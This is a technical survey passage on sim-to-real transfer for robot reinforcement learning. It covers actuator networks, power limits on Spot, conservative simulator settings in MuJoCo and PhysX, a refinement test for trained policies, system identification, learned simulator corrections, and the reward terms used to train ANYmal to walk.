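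Filters on sensor readings cause a similar delay. To suppress noise and vibration, Tao and colleagues smoothed BlackPanther2's joint and body measurements with a 10-hertz filter and its estimated speed, height and foot contacts with a 3-hertz filter. These filters do not directly limit the policy's commands.

Lower control gains make each joint behave like a softer spring, so abrupt commands produce smaller torques. A sudden change of 0.2 radians in the target angle produces 12 Nm at a stiffness of 60 Nm per radian, but 32 Nm at BlackPanther2's hip stiffness of 160. Softer joints are also less sensitive to delay. However, they follow targets less accurately, and the policy has to set a target past the desired angle to produce a large torque.

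In some simulators, high gains look safer than they are. Bullet, the engine that Tan and colleagues used, has a built-in position controller that chooses the torque so that the joint meets its target condition at the end of the time step. A real controller can react only to the angle it has already measured. With high gains, the simulated joint can stay steady while the real one oscillates. Tan and colleagues replaced the built-in controller with one that uses the current angle and speed, which also removed what seemed to be excessive damping. Training had previously produced only a slow walk, but after the change it produced a gallop that reached about 1.34 meters per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot.

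### Actuator networks

The neural network that Rudin and colleagues used to simulate ANYmal's motors is called an actuator network. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues had earlier trained one for ANYmal in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), because the robot's motors respond with a delay that varies with the size of the movement. The network's inputs were the joint's speed and its distance from the target angle, each measured at the current moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier.

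Hwangbo and colleagues collected the data for such a network on the robot, though it can also come from a motor on a test bench. They moved ANYmal's feet in waves of 5 to 10 centimeters, at 1 to 25 cycles per second, and pushed the robot by hand to vary the data. Because all twelve joints use the same type of motor, less than four minutes of movement produced over a million samples.

The network's average error was 0.74 Nm on held-out samples of motion that the researchers had designed, compared with 3.55 Nm for an ideal motor model. On motion from the trained walking policies, the errors rose to 0.97 Nm for the network and 5.74 Nm for the ideal model.

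Hwangbo and colleagues then trained policies with an ideal motor and with a hand-built model that they had tuned for more than a week. On the real ANYmal, neither policy took a step without falling, and the legs shook violently, probably because of delays that the models had missed. The policy trained with the network walked for five minutes without failing. Another, trained for speed, reached 1.5 meters per second on the robot and 1.58 in simulation; the previous record was 1.2. The policies also sent soft position commands, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) calls "low-impedance", but the comparison still favors the network because the training was otherwise identical.

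An actuator network can also have exploitable errors. Like the learned simulators that Singh audited, it is least reliable far from its training data, and a policy can move there if the errors increase its reward. Hwangbo and colleagues found that data covering too narrow a range of frequencies led to unnatural oscillation during training. The network also needs accurate torque measurements, which many robots cannot provide. Because it treats each motor separately, it cannot represent the drop in battery voltage when all the motors are under heavy load at once.

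### Power limits on Spot

In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) tuned a motor model for Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot. They delayed each simulated command by 5 milliseconds, the delay they had measured, and adjusted joint friction and the knee's torque-speed limits until simulated motion resembled recordings of the robot. They then retrained with the adjusted values and small changes to the reward. Spot's top speed on hardware rose from 3.8 to 5.2 meters per second, and the robot managed gaits in which all four feet leave the ground, which had previously failed.

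The higher speed doesn't prove that the new limits closed an exploit. The search for those limits raised the maximum knee torque from 70 Nm to 97 Nm in one direction and 109 Nm in the other. If the earlier policy trained with the starting values, some of the improvement came from letting the new policy use strength the robot already had. Friction changed at the same time, so the result doesn't separate its effect from that of the torque limits.

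Miller and colleagues also found that when Spot swung its legs quickly, the knees still produced less torque in one direction than the policy commanded, so each swing took longer than in simulation. They attributed this to limits on how the robot distributes power, which their model did not include. A policy could keep every knee within its torque-speed limit while requiring more power than Spot could deliver.

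In *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) added more accurate models of Spot's power system and motors to the simulator. They trained Spot to imitate animated movements, and the real robot then performed continuous backflips without further training. Its joint angles differed from the animation by 0.19 radians (11 degrees) on average, the largest error of any motion they tested. They attribute such deviations to animations that the robot could not physically follow exactly. The backflips are good evidence that a policy trained with power limits can work close to Spot's physical limits. However, the ablation experiments used a simulated Atlas humanoid and varied the training method, not the power model, so they don't show how much worse the Spot policy would have done without those limits.

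## Conservative simulator settings

Engineers can limit many contact and integration exploits just by changing simulator settings. The table lists the main ones by their names in MuJoCo, taken from its *XML Reference*, and in Isaac Lab, which passes the settings to PhysX.

| Setting | MuJoCo | PhysX through Isaac Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | `timestep` | `dt` |
| Solver iterations and tolerance | `iterations`, `tolerance` | `solver_position_iteration_count`, `solver_velocity_iteration_count` |
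| Integrator | `integrator` | No choice |
| Contact stiffness and damping | `solref`, `solimp` | `compliant_contact_stiffness`, `compliant_contact_damping` |
| Contact margin | `margin`, `gap` | `contact_offset`, `rest_offset` |
| Cap on push-out speed | None | `max_depenetration_velocity` |
| Velocity limits | None | `max_linear_velocity`, `max_angular_velocity` |
| Self-collision | `filterparent`, `contype`, `conaffinity` | `enabled_self_collisions` |
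| Collision geometry | `type` of each shape | `physics:approximation` |

### Time step, solver and integrator

A shorter time step restricts the widest range of exploits, including sinking into the floor, jumping through thin walls and gaining energy from the integrator, but it takes more computation. MuJoCo's default is 0.002 seconds. Its documentation advises users who run optimization to make the step "as large as possible", but the longest stable step also leaves the largest errors for a policy to exploit.

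*IndustReal* simulated its assembly tasks at 120 physics steps per second, the highest rate practical on the available computers. At that rate, a peg moving at 10 centimeters per second travels 0.83 millimeters per step, more than the 0.5 to 0.6 millimeters of clearance in the holes. The peg could therefore enter the wall before the physics engine reacted, and *IndustReal* also had to filter out episodes with deep penetration.

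The physics step can be shortened without making the policy act more often. In Isaac Lab, `decimation` sets how many physics steps follow each command, and in Genesis, `substeps` divides each step into shorter ones. PhysX can also check a body's path between two steps if the user turns on `enable_ccd`. This catches a fast fingertip that would otherwise pass through a thin panel, but it takes more computation and doesn't stop a slow fingertip from pressing into the panel. MuJoCo's `ccd_iterations` has a similar name but controls collision detection between convex shapes.

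More solver iterations limit exploits that depend on contact forces the solver hasn't finished computing, such as squeezing a light part between heavy ones. MuJoCo stops after 100 iterations by default, or earlier if the remaining improvement falls below a tolerance of $10^{-8}$. In PhysX, each body has its own iteration count. According to Isaac Lab's *simulation cfg*, the solver takes the highest count among the bodies and limits it to the scene's range, 1 to 255 by default. Raising the robot's count therefore has no effect if another object already has a higher one, or if the scene's maximum is too low.

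PhysX also offers an extra stabilization pass. Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration* recommends it only below 30 physics steps per second and warns that it corrupts the contact sensor's force readings, but the example on the same page turns it on at 120 steps per second. With the pass on, a reward that penalized hard impacts would use incorrect forces.

MuJoCo's default integrator, Euler, calculates joint damping from the new velocity, which keeps it stable. Euler doesn't do this for the damping in a simulated motor controller, so a large $k_d$ on a light joint can still add energy. The recommended implicitfast integrator calculates both kinds of damping from the new velocity. It is only slightly slower, taking 0.53 milliseconds per step compared with Euler's 0.50 in a test scene with 627 degrees of freedom, according to a copy of MuJoCo's changelog on PyUp.

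A badly chosen damping curve can speed a joint up instead of slowing it down, and changing the integrator won't fix this. MuJoCo lets users describe a joint's damping with several terms, such as $v - 0.1\,v|v|$. This curve resists motion below 10 radians per second but accelerates the joint at higher speeds. MuJoCo doesn't check for such curves, so users have to check for them.

### Contact stiffness, friction and margin

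In MuJoCo, the first `solref` value is a time constant that sets how quickly a contact should remove overlap. A shorter time constant makes the contact stiffer, so a policy can't press as far into a wall, but stiff contacts need short time steps. A safety setting called `refsafe` therefore raises any time constant shorter than two time steps. Newton users who set either the stiffness or the damping of a contact to zero may not get the contact they expect, because Newton's MuJoCo solver then uses the defaults, a time constant of 0.02 seconds and critical damping.

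Stiffer contacts don't fully prevent a pushed object from creeping, but MuJoCo has two settings that help. `impratio` makes friction harder relative to the normal force without raising the friction coefficient. `noslip_iterations` adds a pass after the main solver to suppress slipping; it is off by default and requires extra computation. Either setting would reduce the reward a policy can get by pushing gently on a cabinet for a whole episode.

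By default, MuJoCo approximates the friction cone with a pyramid. Unlike the pyramid described earlier, which allowed too much friction, this one lies inside the true cone, so friction is up to 29% too weak in diagonal directions. This could help a policy that has to slide an object. The `elliptic` option removes this error. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the elliptic cone is closer to physical reality, but the pyramid sometimes makes the solver faster and more robust.

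A contact margin makes the engine respond before two surfaces touch. In MuJoCo, forces begin when the distance between two shapes falls below the sum of their `margin` values. A total of 5 millimeters would be enough for the foot in the earlier example, which moved that far between collision checks. But the robot would then stand almost 5 millimeters above the floor, and a peg would no longer fit into a tight hole. MuJoCo's `gap` setting extends the detection distance without producing any force.

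PhysX has separate settings for the distance at which it starts generating contacts and the distance at which bodies settle. Isaac Lab's *isaaclab physx.sim.schemas* lists these as `contact_offset` and `rest_offset`. A larger contact offset lets the solver start handling a landing before impact without leaving the robot hovering, but it adds contacts to process.

### Caps on speed

Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sim.schemas.schemas_cfg* includes `max_depenetration_velocity`, which limits how fast the engine may push overlapping bodies apart. In the earlier example of a body thrown 20 centimeters into the air, a limit of 0.5 meters per second would reduce the height to about 1.3 centimeters.

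A lower cap also makes overlaps last longer. At 0.05 meters per second, the engine needs 0.2 seconds to remove one centimeter of overlap, and a policy could use that time to push a part further through a wall. The cap doesn't limit how many times a policy can press its feet into the floor to gain a little height.

MuJoCo has no such cap, but its contact time constant has a similar effect on shallow overlaps. With the default settings and no other forces, bodies that overlap by one centimeter separate at no more than about 0.18 meters per second. This maximum speed is proportional to the depth of the overlap and doubles if the time constant is halved.

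PhysX can also cap the total speed of each body, which stops a robot that has gained a huge amount of energy from flying across the room. A high cap won't catch a 10% energy gain per bounce, but a low cap creates a new error by removing speed without any physical force. For example, a robot that falls half a meter should land at about 3.1 meters per second. With a cap of 2, it lands with only 41% of the energy, and a policy could learn to jump from heights that would break the real machine. Isaac Lab sets the angular speed cap in degrees per second, so a user who enters 30, thinking the unit is radians, limits the body to about half a radian per second.

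### Self-collision and collision shapes

Self-collision stops a policy from swinging one leg through the other. In Isaac Lab, `enabled_self_collisions` turns it on for a whole robot. MuJoCo checks a robot's parts against each other by default but skips parts joined directly to each other, because their shapes usually overlap at the joint. It still checks a thigh against the trunk if a small hip part connects them, so if their shapes overlap, the engine constantly pushes them apart. Shrinking the shapes or excluding that pair is safer than turning off all self-collision. The extra checks take time, and mistakes in the collision code can create new exploits, as Sims's jumping creatures showed.

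More detailed collision shapes restrict penetration exploits in assembly, where a convex hull would fill in a thread or a hole. The engine also needs enough contact points, because two flat faces touching at a single point may slide or wobble. MuJoCo's `multiccd`, on by default, finds several points for such pairs. For shapes described by signed distance functions, MuJoCo searches for contacts from 40 starting points and takes 10 iterations from each. The search may miss contacts on a complicated part, and more starting points take more time.

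All these contacts also need memory. Like MuJoCo Warp, PhysX doesn't enlarge its contact buffers while running on a GPU, and buffers that are too small can cause a crash or silently drop contacts. The default sizes suit walking tasks with a few hundred copies of the robot. Isaac Lab's documentation tells users to treat any warning about a full buffer as a hard failure. If users ignore these warnings, a policy could gain from piling up contacts until some disappear.

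### A refinement test for trained policies

A team can check whether a policy depends on the simulator's numerical settings by halving the time step, doubling the solver iterations and rerunning the policy without retraining. A large fall in average return is evidence that the policy depends on those settings. The test can take up to four times as much computation per simulated second, but this applies only to evaluation.

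A team that halves the physics timestep has to keep the rest of the task the same. A policy that acted every four steps of 0.005 seconds should now act every eight steps of 0.0025 seconds. The team also has to convert any delay, filter or reward defined per physics step. It should tighten MuJoCo's solver tolerance too, since the solver may otherwise stop at the same accuracy as before.

Halving the step can also change the contacts. Suppose a MuJoCo model sets a contact time constant of 0.005 seconds with a 0.005-second step. The safety setting raises the time constant to 0.01 seconds, but after the step is halved, it leaves the time constant at 0.005. The contacts become about four times as stiff, so the test no longer isolates the numerical error. Setting the time constant to 0.01 seconds in both runs avoids this.

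Comparing single episodes would be misleading because contact can make motion chaotic. A foot that lands slightly earlier may grip instead of slipping, and the next footfall then starts from a different position. If each footfall tripled the difference between two runs, a one-nanometer difference would grow to about 1.4 centimeters after 15 footfalls. A sound policy can therefore fall in one run and not in the other, while its average return barely changes.

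The number of episodes needed depends on how much the returns vary. If their standard deviation is 20% of the mean, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2.8% with 100 episodes per setting, so a 5% fall could be chance. With 1,000 episodes per setting, the standard error is 0.9%, and the same fall would be clear. *IndustReal* tested each of its simulated policies with 1,000 trials on each of five random seeds, which would be enough for most comparisons. An exploit that occurs in only a few episodes can still have little effect on the average, so the team should also compare the share of unusually high returns.

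Halving the time step repeatedly shows whether a policy's average return is converging. If the return goes from 100 to 90 and then to 85, the second drop is half the first, which suggests a limit of about 80. Contact makes such estimates rough. MuJoCo's documentation describes a model-dependent range in which the step is "just right", and going below it wastes time without a meaningful gain in accuracy. When further halving no longer changes the return, the step has probably reached that range.

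A drop in return doesn't prove an exploit, because the policy may have adapted to slightly softer landings. To check, the team can run a policy that already works on the real robot through the same test. If its return drops by a similar amount, the simulator changes are probably the cause. The team can then retrain with the finer settings, which also shows whether the policy learns another exploit.

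Passing the test is weaker evidence, because refinement reduces only some errors. The gap under a skidding foot in MuJoCo shrinks in proportion to the time step, so the test could expose a policy that relies on it. But an ideal motor delivers impossible torque at any time step, and legs without self-collision still pass through each other.

### Damping the real arm lacked

Engineers often add friction and damping to keep a simulation stable. This removes energy that an exploit could use, but the values usually have no physical basis. Under *IndustReal*'s policies, the real robot arm at first stopped noticeably away from its targets. Removing all arbitrary friction and damping from the simulator and robot model partly solved the problem.

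The remaining error came mainly from uneven friction in the real joints and imperfect compensation for gravity. Each of the policy's actions normally sets a target relative to the arm's current position. The team instead applied each action to the previous target, so the target kept advancing if friction held the arm back. This reduced the average error on the real arm to about 2 millimeters.

A conservative setting can make the physics less realistic, and a policy can exploit that too. For example, extra damping gives a simulated arm braking that the real arm lacks. MuJoCo's `boundmass` and `boundinertia`, which set a minimum mass and inertia for every body, carry a similar risk. The documentation describes them as a quick fix for poorly designed models. Shorter time steps, an implicit integrator and the measured inertia of the motor's rotor can stabilize the simulation without making the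 physics less realistic.

### The argument against strict realism

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that a realistic simulator can also prevent a policy from learning. Early in training, a walking policy tries random target joint angles. On a light robot, this produces rapid stuttering that soon turns into small steps. A heavy humanoid needs stiffer joints to hold itself up, so the same random targets quickly require more torque than its motors can supply.

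They support this with a scaling argument. The stiffness $K_p$ that a joint needs grows with the robot's mass times its length. If every dimension grows by a factor $c$, mass grows by $c^3$ and the required stiffness by $c^4$, while the motor's maximum torque $\tau_{\max}$ grows only with its volume:

$$\frac{K_p}{\tau_{\max}} \propto \frac{c^4}{c^3} = c$$

A robot twice as large needs joints 16 times as stiff but has motors only eight times as strong. A random movement that uses 40% of the small robot's available torque uses 80% of the large one's. Lower stiffness makes learning easier, but the policy then transfers badly to the real robot.

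They also object to the engineering time that tuning takes. Parameters tuned to make one simulator match the robot may not work in another, so teams often keep the simulator they have already tuned, even when another would be better for training.

Morgenstein and colleagues propose two simulators. The first, the support simulator, makes learning easy. For Apptronik's Apollo humanoid, they used an Isaac Lab model with soft joints and no joint friction, delay, torque limits or speed limits. While the policy learned to walk, a second network learned to predict the robot's next joint angles, body positions and foot contacts. The researchers then froze this network and used its predictions as a reference motion in the validation simulator, a MuJoCo model carefully matched to the real Apollo. There they trained a new policy to imitate the motion using the real robot's joint stiffness.

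The real Apollo could then run the new policy without further training. However, the researchers report only one case, with no success rates and no comparison with a policy trained directly in the MuJoCo model. The workflow still needs conservative settings. If the first policy walks with impossible torque, the second can't copy the motion exactly and loses reward. But the second policy trains in the validation simulator and can exploit any errors there. The argument concerns motors, joint stiffness and delay, and gives no reason to think that long time steps or unfinished contact forces help a policy learn.

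### What newer engines change

Newton 1.0 can detect collisions with signed distance functions made directly from a part's design files, so engineers don't have to approximate a connector with simpler shapes. Its hydroelastic contact model can change the force smoothly as a fingertip rolls across an object, without a jump when the engine finds a different set of contact points. This should make it harder for a policy to exploit a grasp that depends on a few badly placed points.

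NVIDIA claims that hydroelastic contact leads to better transfer to real robots. By NVIDIA's own figures, MuJoCo Warp runs 252 times as fast as MJX for walking and 475 times as fast for manipulation on one of the company's workstation GPUs. These figures don't measure accuracy. A team could use the extra speed for shorter time steps and more solver iterations, or for more training with the same simulator errors.

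There is less independent evidence for the new options. Le Lidec and colleagues compared contact models in 2023, before Newton's release, so their results can't confirm that the options work. The results do suggest that better collision detection won't fix every contact error. It locates contacts more accurately, but if Newton then uses MuJoCo Warp to calculate the forces, that contact model's errors at sliding contacts should remain. The evidence for signed distance functions is stronger, since *IndustReal* used them in Isaac Gym and completed 100 of 120 real insertions. But NVIDIA researchers co-wrote that work too, and it tested an older engine.

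Teams that switch engines also have to choose their settings again. Newton's MuJoCo solver defaults to implicitfast, whereas MuJoCo itself still defaults to Euler. According to Isaac Lab's *Solver Transitioning*, existing scene files still work with Newton, but the solver settings need changing and can significantly affect the robot's behavior. Teams therefore have to repeat the refinement test in Newton for any policy that passed it in PhysX.

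## Fitting the simulator to measurements of the real robot

A team needs measurements from the real robot to correct a wrong mass or friction coefficient, because a shorter time step only makes the engine calculate more accurately with the same wrong values. Suppose a simulated floor has too much grip, and a policy learns to turn corners faster than the real robot could. A recording of the real robot skidding in such a corner reveals the error. Once the team lowers the simulated friction to match the recording, the simulated robot skids too, and turning at that speed no longer earns extra reward.

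This only works if the simulator has a parameter that can represent the error and the recordings include motion that the error affects.

### Choosing parameters that reproduce a recording

Engineers call the estimation of a simulator's parameters from measurements system identification. In the basic version, they record the real robot, replay the same commands in simulation from the same starting state, and choose the parameters that bring the two motions closest together:

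$$\xi^{\star} = \arg\min_{\xi}\sum_i D\big(\tau_i^{\text{real}},\,\tau_i^{\text{sim}}(\xi)\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is again one full set of parameters, $\tau_i^{\text{real}}$ is the $i$-th recorded motion, $\tau_i^{\text{sim}}(\xi)$ is its simulated counterpart, and $D$ measures the difference between the two motions, for example as the sum of squared position errors.

A close match doesn't prove that the parameters are right. If a robot pushes a box of mass $m$ across a floor with force $F$, the box accelerates at

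$$a = \frac{F}{m} - \mu g$$

Suppose a push of 10 newtons accelerates the box at 3 meters per second squared. The box could weigh 2 kilograms and have a friction coefficient of about 0.20, or weigh 2.5 kilograms and have a coefficient of about 0.10. Both pairs reproduce the recording, but for a push of 20 newtons they predict accelerations of 8 and 7 meters per second squared. If the team picks the wrong pair, a policy that learns to push hard will rely on an acceleration that the real box doesn't have. A second recording at 20 newtons would be enough to tell the two pairs apart.

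The same ambiguity occurs in robot joints. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, found that joint compliance and damping had somewhat opposite effects on a robot arm's behavior, so more damping could make up for too much compliance.

### How well fitted engines reproduce real impacts

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) fitted the friction, stiffness and damping of three physics engines to 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimeter acrylic cube onto a wooden table. With the best parameters, the simulated cube's position was off by an average of 13.5% of its width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo. Drake and Bullet produced too little bounce, so the cube occasionally slid when it should have bounced onto another face. MuJoCo's cube bounced more, but its impacts were softer and it sank deeper into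 the table. The tosses that all three engines simulated poorly often involved an edge or corner striking with friction.

The researchers measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 by tilting the surface until the cube slid. The best-fitting values were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet, probably because each value compensated for other errors in that engine's contact model. A team that changes engines should therefore fit the parameters again.

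Acosta and colleagues also simulated 22 landings of Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo. They applied the torques measured at the real motors and compared the simulated motion with the real motion over 50 milliseconds around each impact. Both engines matched the vertical motion of the pelvis well, and a wide range of contact parameters worked about equally well. The researchers conclude that extensive identification of contact parameters is unnecessary.

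That advice is reasonable for predicting similar landings but riskier for reinforcement learning. Cassie's feet mostly gripped the floor, so changing the friction coefficient barely affected how well the simulation matched the recordings. A policy that learned to skid would depend on a coefficient that the recordings could not determine.

### Train, run, refit, retrain

One round of fitting may not be enough, because the new policy can move in ways that the old recordings don't cover. In *Grounded action transformation for sim-to-real reinforcement learning*, Hanna, Desai and colleagues (2021) therefore describe repeating the fitting in a loop. The team runs a policy on the robot, adjusts the simulator to match the recordings, trains new policies in the adjusted simulator and tests them on the robot. It then starts the next round with recordings of the best policy. If that policy has exploited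 another simulator error, its failure on the robot gives the team data about that error.

Chebotar and colleagues automated such a loop in an algorithm called SimOpt. It fits a probability distribution $p_\phi$ over the parameters instead of a single set, and the policy trains on simulators drawn from that distribution. After each round of real trials, SimOpt looks for a new distribution that reduces the average difference from the recordings:

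$$\min_{\phi_{i+1}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_{\phi_{i+1}}}\big[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\text{real}})\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\phi_{i+1}}\,\|\,p_{\phi_i}\big)\le\epsilon$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. SimOpt limits this change because it generates the simulated motions with the current policy, which may behave poorly in very different simulators. It runs the policy instead of replaying the recorded commands because replaying them would require the exact real state, which the team could not always measure. In one task, for example, they could not track the changing bend of a rope.

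In that task, a robot arm had to swing a peg on the rope into a tilted hole. Each round used three real attempts and 9,600 simulations per update of the distribution. The first policy missed the hole, but after two rounds the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In a second task, opening a drawer, the robot at first pushed so hard on the handle with one finger that its gripper opened. After one round it succeeded in all 20 trials. These results show that fitting improved transfer, but not that it closed an exploit, because ordinary modeling errors could also have caused the early failures.

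Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, skip the comparison of motions and use only the return on the real robot. Their algorithm, Bayesian Domain Randomization, solves two nested problems:

$$\phi^{\star} = \arg\max_{\phi} J_{\text{real}}\big(\theta^{\star}(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta^{\star}(\phi) = \arg\max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

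The inner problem is ordinary training on simulators drawn from $p_\phi$. For the outer problem, the algorithm tests the resulting policy on the robot and records its average return. A statistical model then predicts the return for untried distributions and the uncertainty of each prediction, and the algorithm uses both to choose the next distribution. The model needs data from about 5 to 10 trained and tested policies before its predictions become useful.

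Judging a simulator by the real returns of its policies gives some protection against exploits, since a simulator that encourages them will produce policies with low real returns. But the algorithm can't tell an exploit from a failed training run, because both lead to a low return. It may also keep an inaccurate simulator that happens to produce good policies, and the error could matter when the team changes the task.

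The researchers tested the method on a pendulum that had to swing itself upright and on a robot arm that had to catch a ball in a cup. They trained 20 policies with each method and ran each policy five times, for a total of 700 real trials. On the pendulum, policies trained without randomization failed, although they had solved the task in simulation. The median policy succeeded under Bayesian Domain Randomization, SimOpt and randomization with a fixed distribution, but results varied much more with fixed randomization. Bayesian Domain Randomization also did better than fixed randomization on the ball task. The researchers couldn't test SimOpt on that task because the robot recorded no motion for it to match.

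### Collecting data where the simulator is wrong

Recordings of ordinary walking may not reveal an exploitable error, such as a wrong simulated response when the knees reverse at full torque. A policy that exploits this error produces those reversals, so a few seconds of recorded failure on the robot can be more useful for fitting the simulator than an hour of ordinary walking.

Dann and colleagues search for such situations deliberately. They train a policy to collect data by rewarding it for reaching states where a learned simulator predicts badly. A separate network estimates the prediction error. The simulator then trains on the new data, and the search repeats. They prove that the gap between any policy's simulated return and its true return is bounded, up to a constant, by the largest error such a data-collecting policy can accumulate.

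They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, comparing it with ordinary training on data that contained too few difficult situations, such as ground contact. The method reduced prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, but its average error on the pendulum task was 38% higher. In a separate experiment, they trained policies for four tasks entirely inside the learned simulators and tested them in MuJoCo, which stood in for the real world. The policies came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while policies from a conventionally trained simulator failed on three.

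There were no hardware tests. Each simulator in the second experiment used a million steps of data, which would take a real robot more than five hours to collect at 50 commands per second. A robot that spends hours looking for hard impacts and joint limits is likely to break. Engineers can reduce the risk by reproducing only part of the behavior, for example by driving a single motor through the same reversals on a test bench.

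Bad data can also make the fit worse. In the pendulum experiments, Muratore and colleagues saw SimOpt settle on extreme parameters, which made the next policy useless. That policy produced poor recordings for the next fit, a cycle they call a "downward spiral". They suggest repeating the training if a policy does badly even in simulation.

### Learned corrections

When no parameter can represent an error, engineers can train a neural network to correct it. Actuator networks do this for motors. Grounded action transformation, the method that Hanna and colleagues introduced, corrects the whole simulator by changing the policy's commands before they reach it:

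$$g(s,a) = f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}\big(s,\,f_{\text{real}}(s,a)\big)$$

The first network, $f_{\text{real}}$, learns from recordings to predict the real robot's next state. The second, $f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}$, finds the command that would produce the same state in the simulator. If a simulated knee moves twice as far as the real one for the same command, the correction sends the simulator a weaker command, and the policy no longer benefits from the extra strength. The method doesn't require access to the engine's internal parameters.

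Hanna and colleagues used this method to train a walk for the NAO, a small humanoid robot. The new walk was 43.27% faster than the hand-written walk they started from, which was already among the best. *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Karnan, Desai and colleagues, 2020) reports that training in the uncorrected simulator had produced a very unstable walk. However, the NAO policy had only 16 adjustable parameters. Karnan and colleagues found that the method often failed with neural network policies, which have thousands.

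They suspected that errors in the first network were compounding in the second. Their reinforced version trains a single network to choose the change in command, and rewards it for bringing the simulator's next state close to the predicted real one:

$$r = -\,\big\|f_{\text{real}}(s,a) - s_{t+1}\big\|^2$$

As a check, Karnan and colleagues used two identical simulators, so the best correction was to leave every command unchanged. The reinforced version came much closer to this than the original. They then made the torso of a simulated hopping robot 27% heavier and used it in place of a real robot. The reinforced method took three rounds to match a policy trained directly on the heavier robot, while the original did barely better than no correction. They did not test the reinforced version on a physical robot.

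*ASAP* (2025) applies a similar idea to agile movements on humanoids. It replays the commands $a_t^r$ recorded on the real robot and trains a network to add a correction $\Delta a_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t^{r} + \Delta a_t\big)$$

The network earns reward when the simulated body's position, rotation and speed match the recording. It loses reward for large or abrupt corrections, which encourages it to make little or no correction where the simulator is already accurate.

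Changing the motor commands can only correct simulator errors that the motors can counteract. If a contact error throws the simulated robot into the air, there may be no command that would keep it on the ground.

*Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Tan, 2021) describes Google's SimGAN, which corrects contact directly. SimGAN keeps the engine's equations but uses a neural network to set the contact and motor parameters according to the robot's state. For example, the network can make a motor weaker at high speed or a floor softer as the foot sinks in. A second network learns to distinguish simulated motion from recorded motion, and the first earns reward when the second classifies simulated motion as recorded. With less than 10 minutes of data from a soft floor, SimGAN produced much better policies for a hopping robot and a four-legged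 one. The soft floor that stood in for a real one was also simulated, because the researchers had little access to robots in 2020.

The collision correction by He and colleagues was used on a real robot arm. They first trained a network on 100,000 MuJoCo collisions to predict how a block moves after an impact, given the contact parameters. They then used 10 real impacts to estimate those parameters, and adjusted the network for only 10 training steps to avoid overfitting.

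They tested the network on 100 further impacts in each setting. For the half-cylinder, it predicted the motion to within 10% in 76% of cases, compared with 64% for MuJoCo. For the square and triangular blocks, the improvement was only 5 percentage points. A network trained on the 10 real impacts alone did worse than MuJoCo on all three shapes.

When He and colleagues used the corrected simulator to plan single strikes, the blocks stopped 26% to 35% closer to their targets. The square block's final orientation was still off by just over 70 degrees on average, almost as much as with MuJoCo. They attribute the orientation error to MuJoCo's inaccurate modeling of how the block loses spin, which the collision network does not correct.

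### New exploits outside the data

A learned correction can introduce errors that the original engine didn't have. Jiang and Tan warn that a fully learned simulator may violate the laws of physics in situations missing from its training data, as happened in Singh's audit of the ANYmal D simulator. They kept the physics equations in SimGAN to prevent this, but parameters that change with the robot's state can still create energy.

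Suppose a network gives the floor a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per meter while a foot is landing and 22,000 while it is leaving. A foot that sinks 1 centimeter stores 1 joule in the floor and gets 1.1 joules back. During ordinary walking, damping may hide the difference. But a policy could learn to bounce quickly in place and gain a little energy each time, even though every contact force follows the engine's equations.

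The correction by He and colleagues needs a separate network for each block shape, and its simulated training collisions covered only impact speeds from 0.2 to 0.8 meters per second and strikes within 15 degrees of head-on. If a policy can strike faster or farther from head-on, the network must extrapolate, and training will favor any prediction that moves the block closer to its target.

A team can limit the policy to the range of the data, or reduce the correction to zero outside it. The second option brings back the original engine's errors outside that range, but the engine's equations still apply there. Limiting the size of the correction everywhere also limits how much a policy can gain from a wrong correction, but too tight a limit would leave real errors uncorrected. In the floor example, the team could require the stiffness to stay constant throughout each contact, which would remove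 that source of energy without any new data.

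## Physical penalty terms in the reward

Some simulator errors remain after a team has chosen safe settings and fitted the parameters. The team can make exploiting these errors less rewarding by subtracting reward for the behavior involved, such as huge torques or rapid trembling. The exploit still works because a penalty doesn't correct the physics, and whether training settles on it depends on how much reward it brings and how much the penalty takes away.

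### The reward that taught ANYmal to walk

Rudin and colleagues published the formula and weight for each of their nine reward terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r = \Delta t\,\big[\;&\phi(v^{*}_{xy}-v_{xy}) + 0.5\,\phi(\omega^{*}_{z}-\omega_{z}) + 2\textstyle\sum_f (t_f-0.5)\\
&-4\,v_z^2 - 0.05\,\|\omega_{xy}\|^2 - 0.00002\,\|\tau\|^2\\
&-0.001\,\big(\|\ddot q\|^2+\|\dot q\|^2\big) - 0.25\,\|\dot q^{*}\|^2 - 0.001\,n_c\;\big]
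\end{aligned}
$$

The first line contains the rewards. The function $\phi(x) = \exp(-\|x\|^2/0.25)$ equals 1 when the trunk's velocity $v$ or rotation $\omega$ exactly matches the command, marked with a star. The time a foot spends in the air is $t_f$. The other lines penalize bouncing and rocking, joint torques $\tau$, fast or jerky joint motion, changes in the target angles $q^{*}$, and the number of collisions $n_c$. Since $\Delta t$ is the 0.02 seconds between commands, each weight is an amount of reward per second.

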